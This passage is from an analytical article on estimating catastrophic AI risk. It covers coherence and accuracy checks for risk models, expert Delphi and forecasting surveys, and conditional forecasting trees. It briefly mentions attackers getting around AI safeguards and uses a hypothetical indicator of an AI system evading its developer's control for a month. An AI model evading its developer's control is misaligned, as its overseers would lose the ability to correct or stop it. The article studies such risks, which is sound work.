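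Another coherence check is whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. Murray and colleagues measure importance with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In a model that multiplies its factors, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. If AI doubles the number of attackers, quadruples the chance of success and changes nothing else, the total loss rises eightfold. The number of attackers accounts for a third of the rise (ln 2/ln 8), and the chance of success accounts for the other two thirds. If a second group of experts produces the same order, the model is more stable, but both groups could share the same mistake.

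Coherence checks are still worth running because they catch errors. In the cyber study, the simulated experts sometimes estimated a smaller effect for AI that could do a harder task than for AI that could do only an easier one, despite having information that the more capable system could do both. One human expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

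Randomised trials like the one in biology can test a single step in a risk model, though often only roughly. Suppose a risk model assumes that AI raises novices' success at a hacking task from 10% to 20%, and a trial with 100 people in each group gives exactly those results. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates would run from about 1 to 4, so the trial would be consistent with anything from no effect to a quadrupling. Murray and colleagues add that some steps cannot be tested this way, because nobody can run a realistic trial with a state's best hackers.

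Analysts can also test whether a risk model's assumptions are true, one at a time. They list each assumption with its evidence and a level of confidence, then watch for news that contradicts it. One assumption in the cyber models, for example, is that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards. Analysts could use company usage logs or police reports to see how often attackers do. Participants in the workshop generally agreed that analysts should update the models when such news appears or a much more capable system is released, not only on a fixed schedule.

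The workshop paper also recommends running several models side by side, suggesting that agreement should raise confidence and that disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. Two models might also disagree about the size of the loss but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most, which may be all a decision requires. Comparing models again tests only coherence, because models can agree by sharing an error, as the civil war models trained on leaked data did. The paper's comparison with weather forecasting is only partly apt, because forecasters can score their models every day and give more weight to those that have predicted well, while nobody has a comparable record for models of AI catastrophe.

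The checks of accuracy test only parts of a model, not the complete chain from a benchmark score to a catastrophe or the choice of which chains to model. Workshop participants suggested that many of the models' estimates may be lower bounds because the models cover only some scenarios. That is correct if the estimates for the covered scenarios are accurate, but if those estimates are too high, the total can be too high even when the model omits many other scenarios.

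### What experts say when asked directly

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, run in three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Each expert estimated the harm from whichever of 24 risks fell within their expertise. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. If organisations and governments take no extra measures, the average estimated probability of a catastrophe in the next five years is at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

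| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | With cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, not where the true risk probably lies. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. A few very worried people can raise an average considerably. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the average is 10.8% but the median is 2%.

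The 18 risks can't be combined into one figure either. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they all described the same event. The categories overlap, since a biological weapon designed with AI could count both as a weapon and as a dangerous capability. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study, also warns against adding the risks up.

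A second survey gives lower estimates for more extreme events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts that AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) made in May and June 2026. One question defined a catastrophe as AI directly causing more than 10% of the world's population to die within five years. The survey gives separate median expert forecasts for two scenarios in 2030, one in which AI is still only a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

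| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Different definitions explain much of the gap between the two surveys, because 10% of the world's population is about 800 million people. But another pair of answers is harder to reconcile. The institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts put the chance by 2031 at 25%, or roughly 16% if that answer, like their answer for 2035, assumed the event would happen before 2050. The Delphi experts gave about 21% to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold was a million deaths instead of 50.

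A milder event can't be less likely than a more severe one that includes it. The estimates may conflict partly because the Delphi study counted damage to institutions and reported averages, while the institute asked about a single event and reported medians. The panels also differed. Even so, someone quoting expert opinion on AI risk could choose between figures that imply very different levels of danger.

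Experts and superforecasters disagreed most sharply in the institute's 2022 tournament. Over several months, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts, debated them and revised their answers, but the debate barely narrowed the gap between the groups. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Saeri and colleagues report that the tournament's forecasters gave roughly 3% for extinction from AI, but this was the AI experts' median, about eight times the superforecasters'.

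In the 2026 survey, superforecasters gave the smaller harm event a 70% chance by 2050, slightly more than the experts did, so they aren't simply less worried about AI. In 2022, the two groups disagreed about whether serious harm would go as far as extinction.

### Whether good short-run forecasters deserve trust about 2100

Nobody can score the extinction forecasts. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be weak evidence about which forecast was better, because it is only 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' 0.38% as under the experts' 3% (0.9962/0.97). The tournament therefore also included questions about the next few years, and the institute scored those forecasts in a follow-up published in 2025.

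The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The ratio of the two probabilities means this result favours the experts by 3.7 to 1 as forecasters of AI progress. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on what people and AI systems do with the new abilities.

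The follow-up found no relationship between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so short-run accuracy is no reason to trust either the worried or the unworried forecasters more. Some long-run forecasts may still be better than others. The forecasters answered similar questions with similar skill, so they may have differed too little for a relationship to show, and skill at forecasting three years ahead may not carry over to forecasting 75 years ahead.

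A better short-run test would use many unlikely events, because the dispute is about small probabilities. Suppose the superforecasters assigned a probability of 0.38% to each of 100 independent events and the experts assigned 3%. If none of the events happened, the result would favour the superforecasters by about 14 to 1. Such a test would show which group judges rare events better in general, although AI extinction could still be an exception.

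The 2026 survey's forecasts of cybercrime losses provide a test closer to the subject of AI risk. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Growth at the recent rate would bring losses to about $27 billion, so the 2026 figure may not distinguish the two cases. By 2031 the same growth would bring them to about $87 billion, more than the $70 billion the median expert forecasts even with rapid progress. Data from the next few years will show whether growth slows for other reasons or the experts underestimated it.

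### Conditional trees

Forecasters who disagree about a distant event can look for earlier events that would change their minds. In a conditional tree, each participant estimates the chance that an indicator will appear by some date, the risk of catastrophe if it does, and the risk if it doesn't. The participant's current estimate of the risk must equal the average of those two risks, weighted by the chance of each outcome. For example, two hypothetical forecasters might consider the indicator "by 2030, an AI system evades its developer's control for a month".

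| | Chance that the indicator appears | Risk if it appears | Risk if it does not | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 60% | 10% | 1% | 6.4% |
| Sceptic | 5% | 8% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The two are now 5.5 percentage points apart. They will be two points apart if the indicator appears and half a point apart if it doesn't. They mostly agree about what the indicator would mean and disagree about whether it will appear, so waiting until 2030 would settle most of their dispute.

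Many indicators that sound important would not bring the two forecasters closer on average. Suppose both give another indicator a 50% chance. The worried forecaster's risk estimate would become 8% if it appeared and 4.8% if it didn't, and the sceptic's would become 1.2% or 0.55%. The gap would be 6.8 or 4.25 percentage points, again averaging about 5.5. In general, when two people agree on an indicator's probability, they cannot expect it to narrow their disagreement on average, because each person's expected future estimate equals their present one.

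A standard score for an indicator is the average size of the change it would cause in a forecast. The first indicator scores 0.6 × 3.6 + 0.4 × 5.4, or 4.3 points, for the worried forecaster and 0.7 for the sceptic. In a 2024 study, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to build conditional trees, which produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative such questions would be about human extinction from AI. On a related measure of belief change, the average tree question resolving by 2030 scored nine times as high as popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

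That is evidence that the interviews found questions people care about, but not that the indicators are related to extinction, because the score uses only the participants' own beliefs. An unrelated indicator could score very highly if participants believed it was informative. Participants may also fail to change their minds in the way they predicted. An evaluator can check this by recording their conditional forecasts and asking them again after the indicator resolves, but that tests whether they are consistent, not whether they were right.

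The score also undervalues rare but decisive signs. Suppose a sign has a 0.1% chance of appearing and would raise someone's risk estimate from 1% to 90%. The expected change in the estimate is about 0.18 percentage points. An indicator with a 50% chance of appearing, which would raise the estimate to 1.3% if it appeared and lower it to 0.7% if it didn't, scores 0.3 points, although neither result would probably change what anyone did. Anyone choosing indicators for an alarm should therefore also ask which results would lead to action and whether they would arrive in time.

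The exact wording of a forecasting question also matters. In the 2026 survey, the median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension because the models were already public. Someone who had planned to change their mind if a government stepped in would have to decide whether to follow the question's wording or its purpose.

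### Putting numbers on untested risks

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make a risk assessment easier to correct. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and yearly damage doesn't change, its builders know the model needs fixing. A prediction of a "significant" increase is much harder to prove wrong. Numbers also show where people disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "serious" may discover that one means 1% and the other 30%, and that the difference comes entirely from how many attackers they expect.

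A company that releases a system has acted as if the risk were low enough, even if it refused to put a number on that risk.

The main objection is that people tend to repeat a number without its caveats. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a descriptive reference level, not an objective threshold, and note that small changes in their definitions could move a risk across it. But they also write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and the press release compares the figure with standards in nuclear power and aviation. Those industries base their figures on tested components and long operating records, whereas the Delphi figures are averages of opinions.

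Participants in the workshop warned that a finely divided model may give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. If each step in a ten-step model is a guess, the model has ten places to go wrong, even though it looks more scientific than a single guess. Using AI systems as the experts adds another problem, because the estimates then come from the kind of system whose danger is being assessed.

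Some decisions need more precise estimates than others. Suppose the estimated loss of $20 million a year in the four-step example could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the true figure lies between $2 million and $200 million. A safeguard that halves the loss and costs $500,000 a year is worth buying anywhere in that range. If it costs $5 million a year, it is worth buying at the central estimate but not at the bottom of the range. Nobody could confidently apply a rule that forbids release when the expected loss exceeds $50 million, because the range extends both above and below that limit.
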